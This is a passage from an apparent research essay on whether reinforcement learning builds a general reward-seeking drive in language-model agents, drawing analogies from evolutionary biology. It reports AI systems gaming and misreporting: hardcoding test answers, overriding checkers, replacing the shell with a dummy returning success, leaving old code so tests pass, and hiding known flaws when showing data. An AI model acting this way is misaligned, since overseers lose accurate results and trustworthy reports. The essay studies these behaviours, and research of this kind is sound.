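Sharing emerged only when the initial weights were small. Networks with large initial weights learned the training tasks equally well, but they relied on the random features they already had and failed on untrained combinations. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* also finds that the starting weights strongly affect whether a network develops specialized neurons. A pretrained language model starts with weights that are neither small nor random, so it isn't obvious which case it resembles. Pretraining may well have already given it a strong common feature for tests and graders, which would put *a* closer to 1.

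The networks in the study by Saxe and colleagues also transferred only to new combinations of familiar parts. Each source had been trained with some outputs, so its weights already fed into the shared layer. A completely new source would be like the new environment with an untrained detector. The researchers also chose by hand which pathways were active on each task and trained the networks on correct answers, whereas a coding agent has to work out which of its habits apply and has only a score to learn from.

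### Exploits that spread

Some experiments have measured something like the last step of the route, in which behavior spreads to settings where it was never rewarded. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports on models that learned in one environment to override the program that checked their answers. When the researchers then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the models cheated by hardcoding answers to the visible tests. One model, Qwen3-8B, cheated at a rate of 3% after training to imitate synthetic examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit imperfect rewards, not just one technique.

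Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that training a model to game coding tasks also made it more sycophantic, meaning that it more often gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. Its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The two exploits look quite different, so this is better evidence for a common feature than spread from one coding trick to another.

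It is less clear what the feature represents. The models in this experiment earned reward partly for getting past a second network meant to detect exploits, so they had an incentive to avoid detection in every domain. Ordinary training may not have an incentive that is shared so uniformly. The results would also fit a model that has become more willing to do poor work of any kind, without tracking what a grader wants.

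### Where the route can fail

The habits may have no common feature. Opening the test file might depend on the file's name, while writing a confident summary might depend on the words "write a report". In that case, *a* is zero in the toy calculation, and adding environments doesn't help. Mallen and Shlegeris note that habits tied to a context are quicker and more reliable than reasoning from a general aim, which could favor keeping them separate. They mention a model from Anthropic's research that is motivated to reward hack in coding contexts but behaves well in chat.

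Beigi and colleagues trained detectors on the internal activity of the reward model. The detectors carried over well between sycophancy and padded answers, but did only slightly better than chance between either of these and code gaming. This shows that the exploits leave different traces in the reward model, but not that the model producing them uses different features. The spread of the exploits themselves suggests some overlap in those features.

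Habits can also conflict. If half the environments reward matching the visible tests and the other half penalize it equally, the updates to a shared weight for matching them cancel, and only local weights change. A feature that distinguishes the two kinds of grader would still increase reward in both halves. So conflict prevents training from strengthening crude versions of the common feature and favors an accurate one, provided the network has one to strengthen.

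Unless they join, the habits may just get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, describes asking Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent Anthropic model, to convert a program to a different way of handling tasks that wait on one another. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. When told to remove the old versions, it did only part of the job and didn't mention the rest. Redwood Research guesses that training had made the model reluctant to change existing tests, make tests fail, or expose its own failures. Each reluctance could have earned reward somewhere in training, but together they would have blocked this task. This is one person's interpretation of one episode, but unconnected habits would produce behavior like this.

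As Turner argued, a local habit that already earns full reward leaves no gradient for anything more general. Wu and Tang tested this by switching to easier problems. The stronger of their two models could now solve enough of them honestly and never returned to rewriting the tests, but the weaker one did. They then limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to tampering. The reward for honest solutions therefore had a large effect on whether the exploit grew.

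A commenter on *Physics of RL* argued that if thinking about reward merely calls on a skill the agent needs anyway, training should just improve that local skill, because reward-seeking has drawbacks. On harder tasks, though, existing habits usually miss some of the available reward, and a general aim can help the agent get more of it.

A small difference in reward between two behaviors can take a long time to have any effect. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the alignment research group Geodesic, simulates an agent whose honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks and whose hack always works. If the hack starts out rare, the agent learns the honest approach first, and the remaining difference in reward moves it toward the hack only once it is already doing well. A training run that stopped early enough would produce an honest agent. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a way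 the delay could become permanent. An agent that is penalized for a hack a few times may never try it again, even in a subtler form that would have been rewarded.

### Joining around something other than reward

The habits might also join around a different aim. Reading the tests, writing confident summaries and raising a displayed figure all help satisfy a grader, but they also make the agent look competent, and most of them help finish the task as the environment defines it. Any of these aims could be the common feature in the second step of the route, and the update would strengthen it in the same way.

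If several motives lead to the same actions, reward alone can't determine which one becomes dominant. Geodesic analyzed two motives that earn equal reward in training. As with the choice of a single token, the motive that starts out more common is reinforced more, and its lead grows as long as some worse alternative remains. In the group's simulations, agents with different initial mixtures of motives had indistinguishable training records but behaved differently in a new setting. For language models, this would mean that pretraining strongly influences which motive becomes dominant. If thoughts about doing good work come up far more often in a model than thoughts about graders, its general drive should, other things being equal, form around good work.

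Redwood Research mentions one such neighboring aim, a rough sense of scoring well on the task. The April essay describes another, "apparent-success-seeking", based mainly on long sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, a model had built a set of test questions that gave away part of their own answers. When asked to show some of the data, it presented a neat sample without mentioning any problem, but it named the flaw at once when asked whether there were any issues. Redwood Research thinks a bundle of motives drives much of this behavior, perhaps most of it, and that a more general pull toward looking successful adds to it. That reading is tentative, and a model that was guessing what its graders used to reward might have acted the same way.

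Wu and Tang looked for the common feature inside their models. They wrote pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether they expressed a concept, such as taking an illegitimate shortcut or knowing that an evaluator will check the result. For each concept, they used the average difference in internal activity between the paired sentences as a direction. As tampering spread during training, activity along the shortcut direction rose too, and this activity separated tampering from other attempts almost perfectly. Activity along the evaluation-awareness direction followed tampering less closely and less consistently. The directions barely changed, so training had made the models use an existing feature more, much as the third step of the route requires.

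If that feature drove the tampering, these models were generalizing "take the easy way" rather than "satisfy the grader". But the measurement is only a correlation. Replacing a test with a print statement is a shortcut by any description, so the feature may have represented what the models were writing without causing it.

Reward can also change a model's beliefs without changing its aim. In an example from Mallen and Shlegeris, an agent that wants to do what its developers intend loses points for refusing to hardcode the answer to a mistaken test. Training might make the agent want to hardcode answers, or it might make the agent believe that its developers want hardcoding. In the second case, the agent would stop if the developers persuaded it otherwise.

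These aims lead to different behavior when the grader rewards something unusual. Suppose the grader for the medical-device report gives full marks for a plain admission that the evidence is inadequate, and the agent knows this. A reward-seeker makes the admission, an agent that aims to look successful writes a confident report, and one that aims to finish the task looks for more evidence. Training on tasks like this one would push the common feature toward tracking the grader, because only an agent that does so scores well on all of them. If such tasks are rare, or the other agents lose only a few points on them, an aim that scores nearly as well as reward-seeking can last until training ends.

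## Does a wider range of training tasks favor one general drive?

An agent trained on only a few kinds of task can score well with an aim that nearly matches what the grader rewards. As tasks become more varied, a near match should fail more often, so several researchers expect variety to favor one general drive over many separate habits. This argument is good, but it depends on quantities that hardly anyone has measured.

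### What happens in an unfamiliar environment

The case for one general drive builds on Mallen and Shlegeris's point about environments for which an agent has no habit. Suppose the coding agent, after long practice with unit tests, gets its first spreadsheet task, and the grader compares certain cells with an answer sheet. Its habit of opening the test file doesn't help. In some attempts, the agent considers what its result will be compared with, notices which cells the instructions single out, and takes extra care over those. These attempts score above average, so the update strengthens whatever led to them. Later the developers add a set of chemistry questions, and the same thing happens. Both kinds of task strengthen a general tendency to work out what the grader checks, whereas the chemistry questions don't strengthen a habit specific to spreadsheets.

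Turner acknowledged in 2022 that a broad curriculum might reinforce reward-based thinking through many tasks at once, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, while each task-specific structure would get only narrow reinforcement. He added that the same curriculum selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. In the spreadsheet example, an agent that wanted to do the task well would also have asked what the result was for, and would usually have filled in the right cells.

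Thinking about what the grader checks helps an agent only if it can guess correctly. Even then, the advantage lasts only until the agent learns a task-specific habit that earns it just as much reward, perhaps after a few hundred attempts at a spreadsheet task. A steady supply of new environments should therefore favor a general reward-seeking drive more than long training on a fixed set would.

Even if a wider range of tasks favors one general drive, that drive need not aim at reward. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the same pressure to favor scheming, by which they mean scoring well to gain influence that serves some long-term goal. Redwood Research treats reward-seeking as one of a group of motives that all earn top scores, and thinks reward-seekers "aren't particularly privileged" within that group.

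### Why a few habits may be enough

Many different tasks can share the same grader. Ten thousand programming problems that are all graded by unit tests, for example, effectively have one grader. Even a model trained on a very large set of tasks may therefore need only one motive for each of a few graders, which Mallen and Shlegeris consider highly plausible.

Tests designed to differ can easily share a weakness. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, June 2026) describes a set of coding tasks with many kinds of test, meant to keep any single trick from working on all of them. But every test was a command that returned the exit code 0 if the program passed. During training, GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, learned to replace the computer's command shell with a dummy program that always returned 0. This never became its main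 trick, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with longer training. Finding the trick may have taken some thought about what the tests had in common, but a model that has found it can keep using it out of habit.

Habits are also quicker than reasoning about the grader. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asked whether slowness matters only when it reduces reward, as when developers penalize long responses. The reply was that it can matter in other cases too, because a language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of computation it can do before producing the next token. Training may also favor shorter computations for reasons unrelated to reward.

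The speed of habits is a better argument for keeping them than for doing without a general drive. A reward-seeker could use its habits on familiar tasks and override them only when they would reduce its reward. It would have to recognize those cases, but in all others it would behave just like an agent with only the habits.

### Is one drive simpler than many?

One general motive might take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of specific ones. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) makes a similar suggestion about agents that train in many diverse environments. Successful policies in most of those environments may involve gaining resources or control, and this shared pattern may be simpler to represent than many tailored policies. The paper relies on a theory that training favors the simpler of two solutions that perform about equally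 well. Its example is power, but the same reasoning would apply to reward.

It is hard to say what a measure of simplicity should count. "Do whatever the grader rewards" is a short instruction, but an agent that follows it still has to recognize test files, rubrics and raters, and know how to satisfy each. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that discussions of simplicity usually consider only the goal, not the whole arrangement of weights that produces the behavior. The difference may be small for a pretrained language model, because it already knows what rubrics and test suites are. But it also knows a great deal about doing what people ask, so simplicity could equally favor a general drive to follow instructions.

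### The "Physics of RL" model

*Physics of RL* puts the argument into equations. Its toy model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, depending on whether the agent reasons about getting reward. In a single environment, the expected reward is

$$R = p\,r + (1-p)\,l$$

Here p is the probability that the agent reasons about reward. The agent earns r on average when it does and l when it doesn't. The value l is the *local skill*, which reflects what the agent has learned about this particular environment, and the difference r − l is the *skill gap*.

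All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the toy model writes each as a sigmoid of an unbounded number: p = σ(z), r = σ(x) and l = σ(y). A sigmoid with value s has slope s(1 − s). Training moves z, x and y in proportion to how much each would raise R, which gives three growth rates:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial z} = p(1-p)(r-l) \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial x} = p\,r(1-r) \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial y} = (1-p)\,l(1-l)$$

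Suppose the agent reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, with r = 0.6 and l = 0.4. The tendency to seek reward grows at 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002, while local skill grows at 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24. Reward-seeking attempts earn more, but local skill improves about 120 times as fast because the agent practices it in 99% of its attempts. With only one environment, local skill catches up before the tendency to seek reward changes noticeably.

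The result can also depend on *learnability*, a multiplier on each growth rate that represents how quickly the corresponding quantity responds to training. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and local skill has low learnability. It can also win from an equal start if the agent gets better at it fast enough.

*Transfer* is the degree to which an update in one environment changes the same quantity in another. If a fraction c of each update carries over to every other environment, N environments multiply the growth rate by 1 + (N − 1)c. With full transfer (c = 1) across 100 environments, the tendency to seek reward grows at a rate of about 0.2, close to the rate of 0.24 for local skill.

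Nearly equal rates are still not enough, because the skill gap is shrinking meanwhile. The table shows the results of running the equations forward from the same starting point, with equal learnabilities. In every row, the tendency to seek reward transfers fully.

| Environments | What else transfers | Share of attempts that seek reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Stays near 1% |
| 100 | Nothing | Rises to about 1.5%, then falls |
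| 400 | Nothing | Rises to nearly all |
| 100 | Skill at seeking reward, fully | Rises to nearly all |
| 10,000 | Local skill, at 1% | Rises to about 1.5%, then falls |

In the second row, local skill starts scoring higher than the reward-seeking attempts while those attempts are still rare. From then on, the attempts score below average, so the updates make them rarer.

### Critical diversity

*Physics of RL* defines the *critical diversity* as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. Its main finding is that a lower starting probability of reward-seeking raises the critical diversity, and that the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

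The growth rates show why. While p is small, it grows at a rate of about Np²(r − l). One factor of p is there because reward-seeking attempts are rare, and the other because a given change in log-odds moves a small probability only slightly. Dividing by p² and adding up over training gives

$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{start}}} - \frac{1}{p_{\text{end}}} \approx N\,G$$

where G is the skill gap summed over the time it stays open. Reward-seeking takes off once NG reaches 1/p_start, so the critical diversity is about 1/(G p_start). In the worked case G is about 0.33. An agent that starts at 1% therefore needs about 300 environments, and one that starts at 0.1% needs about 3,000. Taking logarithms turns this relation into a straight line with a slope of −1.

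The essay also reports simulations with less uniform environments. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, and updates transfer better between nearby points. Starting skills and learnabilities vary at random, and the number of environments ranges from 1 to 10,000. The line stayed nearly straight and had a similar slope for three arrangements of the points. The absolute numbers of environments mean little, because the simulations rescaled each arrangement to make the comparison manageable.

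These results assume that reward-seeking is the better strategy on average and transfers at least as well as local skill. The last row of the table shows how much the second assumption matters. When 1% of each local improvement carries over to every other environment, adding environments speeds up local learning too. Transfer can then give the tendency to seek reward at most a hundredfold advantage, but an agent whose tendency starts at 1% needs about three hundredfold, so no number of environments is enough unless skill at seeking reward also transfers.

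Ordinary skills transfer to some extent. *RLVE* (2025) trained four language models on collections of 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, each of which can generate unlimited problems with checkable answers. Every model did better on 50 unfamiliar environments when it had trained on a larger collection. The experiment didn't separate local skill from reasoning about the checker, so either could have contributed to the improvement. But the essay's main example assumes near-zero transfer of ordinary skill, which looks unlikely given these results.

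### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model describes the amplification of existing reward-seeking. If p starts at zero, its growth rate is zero in every environment, and the critical diversity is infinite. The model therefore fits the exploration argument better than gradual assembly. It counts each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, so it can't represent an agent that opens test files partly because of a faint sense that something will check its work. The earlier calculation with a shared weight is closer to gradual assembly, and there too more environments helped the shared part grow. Neither calculation shows scattered habits turning into an explicit concern with reward.

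*Physics of RL* acknowledges that it simplifies by sorting attempts into two kinds, treating reward-seeking as a single number, and assuming that transfers add together. It also trains on all environments at once, but reports that a curriculum of gradually harder tasks seemed to lead to similar conclusions.

Another simplification in the toy model works against reward-seeking: it keeps the two skills separate, so getting better at programming doesn't help an agent when it reasons about the grader. In reality, an agent that has worked out what the tests require still has to write the code. The essay mentions a variant in which local skill also raises the reward from reward-seeking attempts, but not the other way round, and says this would make reward-seeking easier to reach. Suppose that, in the worked case, every gain in the log-odds of local success raises the log-odds of success when seeking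 reward by the same amount. The skill gap then closes much more slowly, and the 100 environments that were too few in the table become enough.

The commenter who objected that reward-seeking may only call on local skills wanted the model to account for effort, but thought this could also favor reward-seeking. If reward-seeking works everywhere and local skills don't, the commenter argued, training should favor it even from a very low start, because learning one thing takes less effort than learning hundreds. A small fixed penalty for reasoning about reward would affect late training as well as early training. Once both skills approach a perfect score, reward-seeking attempts would earn slightly less, and further training would reduce them. This might not happen if reward-seeking had already taken over, because the agent would seldom practice the local habits that could replace it.

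The same commenter noted that arithmetic transfers well across environments and isn't reward-seeking. The equations apply to any pattern that helps in many environments and transfers better than its rivals, because they don't refer to reward as a target. The essay mentions power-seeking as another candidate, and careful reading would be a third. If diverse training gives a model a general drive, we can't tell from the equations which drive it will be.

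A different commenter welcomed the concept of learnability, suggesting that explicit thoughts about reward might lead an agent to try more effective strategies. Reward-seeking could then start out no better than the alternatives but improve faster. However, the commenter also thought it quite plausible that a narrow drive would bring the right strategy to mind more readily.

The equations also follow the average update, while real training uses a limited number of samples. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point can end with different behaviors, depending on what the agent happens to try early on. If the agent seeks reward in one attempt in a thousand and makes eight attempts per problem, most updates would contain no example of reward-seeking. More environments would at least offer more chances to sample one. Geodesic's model has only one task, and the group lists extending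 it to many tasks as future work.

All calculations of this kind may omit some of the forces that shape an AI's motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, says that the selection model leaves out reflection, and that an AI's deliberation about its own motives might be what mainly shapes them.

### Tests with language models

*Physics of RL* proposes to test its predictions on models small enough to study closely. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward gives a language model an advantage, and would first train the model on examples so that it reasons this way often enough to measure. They would then apply reinforcement learning in each environment alone to see whether reward-seeking follows an S-shaped curve, whether a larger skill gap speeds it up, and how much of each change transfers to the other environments.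 Finally, they would train on sets of environments of different sizes. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should be able to grow from a lower starting frequency when the set is larger.

The experiment by Yudelson and Ivanov comes closest to testing this, although they did not vary the number of environments. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a deliberately varied set of exploitable coding environments, without teaching them the exploits beforehand. Both models learned to hack and also hacked more in unfamiliar environments. In one of these, a model could try to speed up a calculation by getting more processors than it was allowed. A trained model found a trick there that the researchers hadn't expected, which was to do the long calculations in advance and reuse the results while the timer was running.

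In other environments, the models missed opportunities that seemed obvious. In one, a maze, they could find a file containing the reward function. They seldom looked for it, but when one did, it exploited the function successfully. In a number-guessing task, both models took the action with the highest reward if they found it, but they rarely explored enough to find it. More often, they tried the first exploit they came up with and stopped.

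Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of hacks and a slight preference for using them, not a general drive for reward. They expected such a drive to produce fairly even gains wherever reward could be gamed, but the gains were very uneven. They also raise the possibility that variety had the opposite effect from the one *Physics of RL* predicts. A model that learns a few memorable hacks might come to see itself as a reward hacker, whereas one that needs many different hacks might learn each one separately. They proposed this after seeing the results, mainly to explain why their models showed so little wider misbehavior, and they admit that it is hard to distinguish from insufficient training.

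The models' failure to explore is weaker evidence against a general drive for reward than it first appears. An agent can have such a drive and still be bad at looking for reward, especially when training slightly penalizes long responses, as it did here. Nearly all the environments also involved software engineering, so the tasks were less varied than the number of exploits suggests.

Højmark and colleagues tested the same two models in a way that depends less on exploration. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents said the reverse. A larger difference between the copies, in the direction of the grader's preference, means that the model's behavior depends more on its beliefs about the grader.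 For GPT-OSS-120b, the copies' rates of writing list comprehensions differed by 33 percentage points before the hacking training and 86 points after it. The change was much smaller for Kimi K2.5.

GPT-OSS's training seems to have strengthened something broader than a set of ways to cheat on tests, at least within programming, because such a set wouldn't explain why the model would follow a grader's preferences in coding style. But the model was already sensitive to the grader at the start, so training looks more like it strengthened an existing tendency than created a new one. And without a comparison model trained on fewer environments, the result can't show that the variety of environments was responsible.

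The choice of model may matter as much as the choice of environments. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. In the toy model's terms, both models had similar skill at the new exploits, but only GPT-OSS had a strong tendency to use it. If reward-seeking behaves the same way under reinforcement learning, a set of environments varied enough to produce a general drive in GPT-OSS might produce only a collection of habits in Qwen.

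## How has evolution built complex functions step by step?

None of the language-model experiments so far has recorded separate habits joining into a general drive, but biologists have studied a similar question for much longer. An eye is too complicated to appear in a single mutation, so its parts must have accumulated in animals that didn't yet have a good eye. Those parts must have survived because they were useful in some other way, or at least did little harm.

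### Evolving programs in Avida

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, traced every step in the evolution of complex functions in *digital organisms*. These are short computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processing time on a software platform called Avida. Each population began as 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. About one copy in five contained a mutation.

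An organism got extra processing time, and so reproduced faster, if it read 32-bit strings and output the result of a logic function with every bit correct. The hardest of the nine functions was EQU ("equals"), which gives 1 wherever two strings agree and 0 wherever they differ. For the strings 1100 and 1010, the answer is 1001. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Computing EQU takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

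The eight simpler functions paid too. The easiest doubled an organism's processing speed, the harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then varied which functions paid:

| Functions that paid | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

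The populations in the last row tried more programs than those in the first, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. But there are more than 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the starting length, so blind search had almost no chance.

No particular simpler function was necessary, because each one was missing from the parent of at least one of the 23 organisms that first performed EQU. But each of those parents could perform at least four simpler functions, and half could perform seven or more. In the population that the researchers examined most closely, the first organism to perform EQU differed from its parent by one mutation. It needed 35 of its 60 instructions to perform EQU, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions.

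These results give some support to both sides of the dispute over reward-seeking. No organism earned the reward for EQU until a mutation had produced a working version, as the exploration argument would lead us to expect. But nearly all the parts of that version had already evolved through rewards for simpler functions, and EQU never evolved without those rewards.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding functions from which EQU could be built. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such useful stages. That is a fair reply about evolution, but because the experiment supplied those stages, we can't learn from it whether a language model's training environments contain similar ones. EQU was also rewarded directly, whereas reward-seeking is rewarded only on tasks where it leads to actions that score better.

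### The eye

Unlike EQU, which either works or doesn't, an eye can work a little before it works well. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) calculated how long a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue would take to become an eye with a focusing lens. The patch has a protective layer on top, receptor cells in the middle and pigment cells underneath. It first sinks into a cup, so that each receptor gets light from fewer directions. The opening then narrows, which sharpens the image, and a lens forms as the protein in the opening becomes denser.

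Nilsson and Pelger assumed that selection always favors seeing more spatial detail. They also assumed that some length, width or protein density changes by only 0.005% per generation. On these assumptions, the whole transformation takes about 364,000 generations. Small changes compound, as a quick calculation confirms:

$$1.00005^{364{,}000} \approx 8 \times 10^{7}$$

This is an 80-million-fold change in total, equivalent to about 1,800 successive changes of 1%. For animals that breed once a year, it would take a few hundred thousand years, which is very short by evolutionary standards.

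*Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* reports a preliminary re-analysis that supports the estimate, but suggests that considering only the eye's geometry may be a limitation. The calculation assumes that the receptor cells already exist and leaves out the nerves needed to use the image. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* also points out that the calculation is a theoretical model, though people sometimes call it a simulation.

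The calculation's most important assumption for this question is that every small change is beneficial. If a path of such changes exists, selection can follow it quickly. But the calculation gives no reason to think that such a path leads from a habit of reading test files to a general concern with graders.

### Old parts with new uses

Jacob (1977), in *Evolution and Tinkering*, compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes things from whatever is lying around, unlike an engineer, who starts with a plan and gets materials to suit it. One of his examples is the lung. Some freshwater fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the esophagus. A larger surface absorbed more, so pouches formed in the esophagus and gradually enlarged into lungs, without any fish benefiting from its descendants' later life on land.

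In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) named parts recruited in this way. An *exaptation* is a feature that is useful now but that selection didn't build for its current role. Their best-known example is the feather. They describe, without vouching for it, a common hypothesis that feathers first spread because they kept animals warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped the animals catch insects, and feathered arms later turned out to be good for flight. In this account, selection reshaped the feathers and skeleton for each new use, and the result happened to suit the next one.

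An exaptation need not have had an earlier use. Gaps between the skull bones of young mammals help the head pass through the birth canal. Gould and Vrba cite Darwin's observation that young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have the same gaps. The gaps seem to be a by-product of how skulls grow.

Pretraining gives a language model many features that reinforcement learning could reuse. A model can represent test suites and marking schemes because this helped it predict text, and the same features could later help it work out what a grader rewards. The internal shortcut direction in Wu and Tang's models became more active without changing much, which may mean that the models reused a feature like this.

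### Bacteria that began to feed on citrate

The best-documented case in living organisms comes from an experiment that began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid that contains a little glucose and much more citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because its gene for a transporter that brings citrate into the cell is switched off. After about 31,000 generations, or 15 years, bacteria in one population began to use the citrate.

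*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) divides the process into three stages. In the first, *potentiation*, earlier mutations created a genetic background in which the new ability could arise. In the second, *actualization*, the ability first appeared. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed one copy of the transporter gene next to a promoter, a kind of genetic switch, that is active when oxygen is present. The bacteria then began making this existing protein in the presence of oxygen, where they had not made it before.

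At first the new arrangement barely worked. When the researchers inserted it into a strain from the same population that couldn't use citrate, the bacteria took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, and then grew only fitfully. In the evolution experiment, the researchers would have moved them to fresh liquid long before that. Even so, the new arrangement gave the strain a competitive advantage of about 1%. During *refinement*, further mutations made the ability much stronger, and the population grew several-fold. Blount and colleagues found that extra copies of the new arrangement could account for this growth. According to later work, a mutation that helps cells take back succinate, which the transporter exports in exchange for citrate, played a large role.

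The first step toward using citrate either was just an extremely rare mutation or depended on the population's earlier history. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, tested this by thawing frozen samples from different dates and letting them evolve again. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. The replays started from 270 strains and produced 17 new citrate users, all from strains of generation 20,000 or later. If a rare mutation had been the only obstacle, early and late strains should have produced citrate users at about the same rate.

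Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, complicated this account. They inserted one switched-on copy of the transporter gene into 25 strains and measured how well each then competed against an otherwise similar strain without it. Along the lineage that eventually used citrate, the effect changed direction twice:

| Strains from | Effect of the first step on fitness | Prospects in competition |
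|---|---|---|
| The start of the experiment | +1.7% | Many rival mutations were better |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | Selection would remove it |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | Rival mutations were better |
| Generation 29,000 onward | +2.4% | Better than a typical successful mutation |

The first figure is uncertain and could be close to zero. If it is right, the first step was already slightly useful at the start, but bacteria that took it would have lost out to others that had become better at using glucose. The first step became likely to succeed only after the easy improvements on glucose had run out. An intermediate stage may therefore need to be more beneficial than any alternative available at the time. This resembles Turner's point that when a habit already earns full reward, a more general motive cannot add to it.

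One of the mutations that helped the bacteria evolve to use citrate also had an unrelated benefit. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, traced it to the gene for the enzyme citrate synthase. The mutation helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product of feeding on glucose. When researchers removed the mutation from the earliest known citrate user, the switched-on transporter became very harmful.

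The other eleven populations have had decades to evolve the same ability and haven't. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question whether this shows that the ability depends on a particular history. Other experiments have produced strong citrate users within weeks by starving bacteria in the presence of citrate. Leon and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the advantage, since even a weak ability to use citrate helps enormously when bacteria have nothing else to eat, whatever their genetic background. By analogy, a training environment that heavily rewards even crude guesses about the grader might produce reward-seeking in models with quite different habits.

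### Crossing a fitness valley

Between generations 10,000 and 20,000, the lineage that later used citrate was separated from that ability by a *fitness valley*, a stretch of an evolutionary path where the intermediate forms do worse than the forms before them. Quandt and colleagues write that most populations are likely to follow only paths without harmful intermediate steps.

Some Avida populations did cross fitness valleys, however. In the one examined most closely, 111 steps led from the ancestor to the first EQU organism, and several lowered fitness. The step just before EQU disabled NAND and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms had the resulting genome, but a descendant of one of them acquired the mutation that produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU required it in that genome. The same was true of the step before EQU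 in two other populations.

Population size helps explain how this can happen. Suppose a harmful mutation arises with probability μ₁ per birth and reduces fitness by a fraction s. A second mutation, with probability μ₂, turns the harmful one into an advantage. In a large population of N individuals, the number carrying the first mutation settles at about Nμ₁/s, so the useful combination arises at a rate of about

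$$\frac{N\mu_1\mu_2}{s}$$

per generation. Take a million individuals, a probability of one in 100,000 for each mutation and a fitness cost of 5%. About 200 individuals then carry the harmful mutation at any time, and the combination appears about once in 500 generations. If the path needs two harmful mutations before the useful one, with the same overall cost, the wait grows to about 2.5 million generations. A large population can cross a narrow valley but will usually be stuck at a wide one.

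Evolution can also cross a fitness valley in other ways. Jacob describes how an accidental duplication of a gene can free one copy to change while the other keeps doing the original job. Other mutations can remove the valley, as they did for the citrate-using bacteria, or a new environment can make the intermediate form useful.

### How gradient descent differs

Reinforcement learning usually trains a single network, so there is no population in which a few poor performers can survive until a lucky change improves them. A coding agent's many attempts at a problem resemble a population only slightly, because they all come from the same weights and no separate copy of the agent survives to build on a bad attempt.

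Gradient descent also has a large advantage over evolution. Mutations are random, and most are harmful or have no effect. A gradient estimates how to adjust every weight at once, so training can make coordinated changes that evolution would have to find one at a time. On a smooth path like the one assumed for the eye, training should be much faster than natural selection, provided the agent's attempts vary enough to show which direction is better.

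Sexual reproduction can combine useful mutations from different lineages, and ordinary training has no equivalent. This may matter little here, because the Avida organisms built EQU while reproducing asexually, and a network's habits already share one set of weights. Lenski and colleagues note that sex could speed up the evolution of complex features, but that asexual reproduction lets a good combination spread intact even if its parts are harmful separately.

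The lack of a population matters more. Chance differences between sampled attempts, or side effects of updates to shared weights, might get a network through a stage that slightly lowers its score. But an intermediate habit that clearly lowers the score is less likely to last in one network than in a population of millions. Building reward-seeking gradually therefore probably depends even more than evolution does on each stage raising the score, or at least lowering it very little.

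## Why did evolution leave human drives as separate proxies?

Natural selection can build complex functions step by step, but it hasn't given people a single drive toward the thing it selects for. That thing is *inclusive genetic fitness*, a measure that the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. It counts the genes an individual passes on through its own offspring, plus those it helps its relatives pass on:

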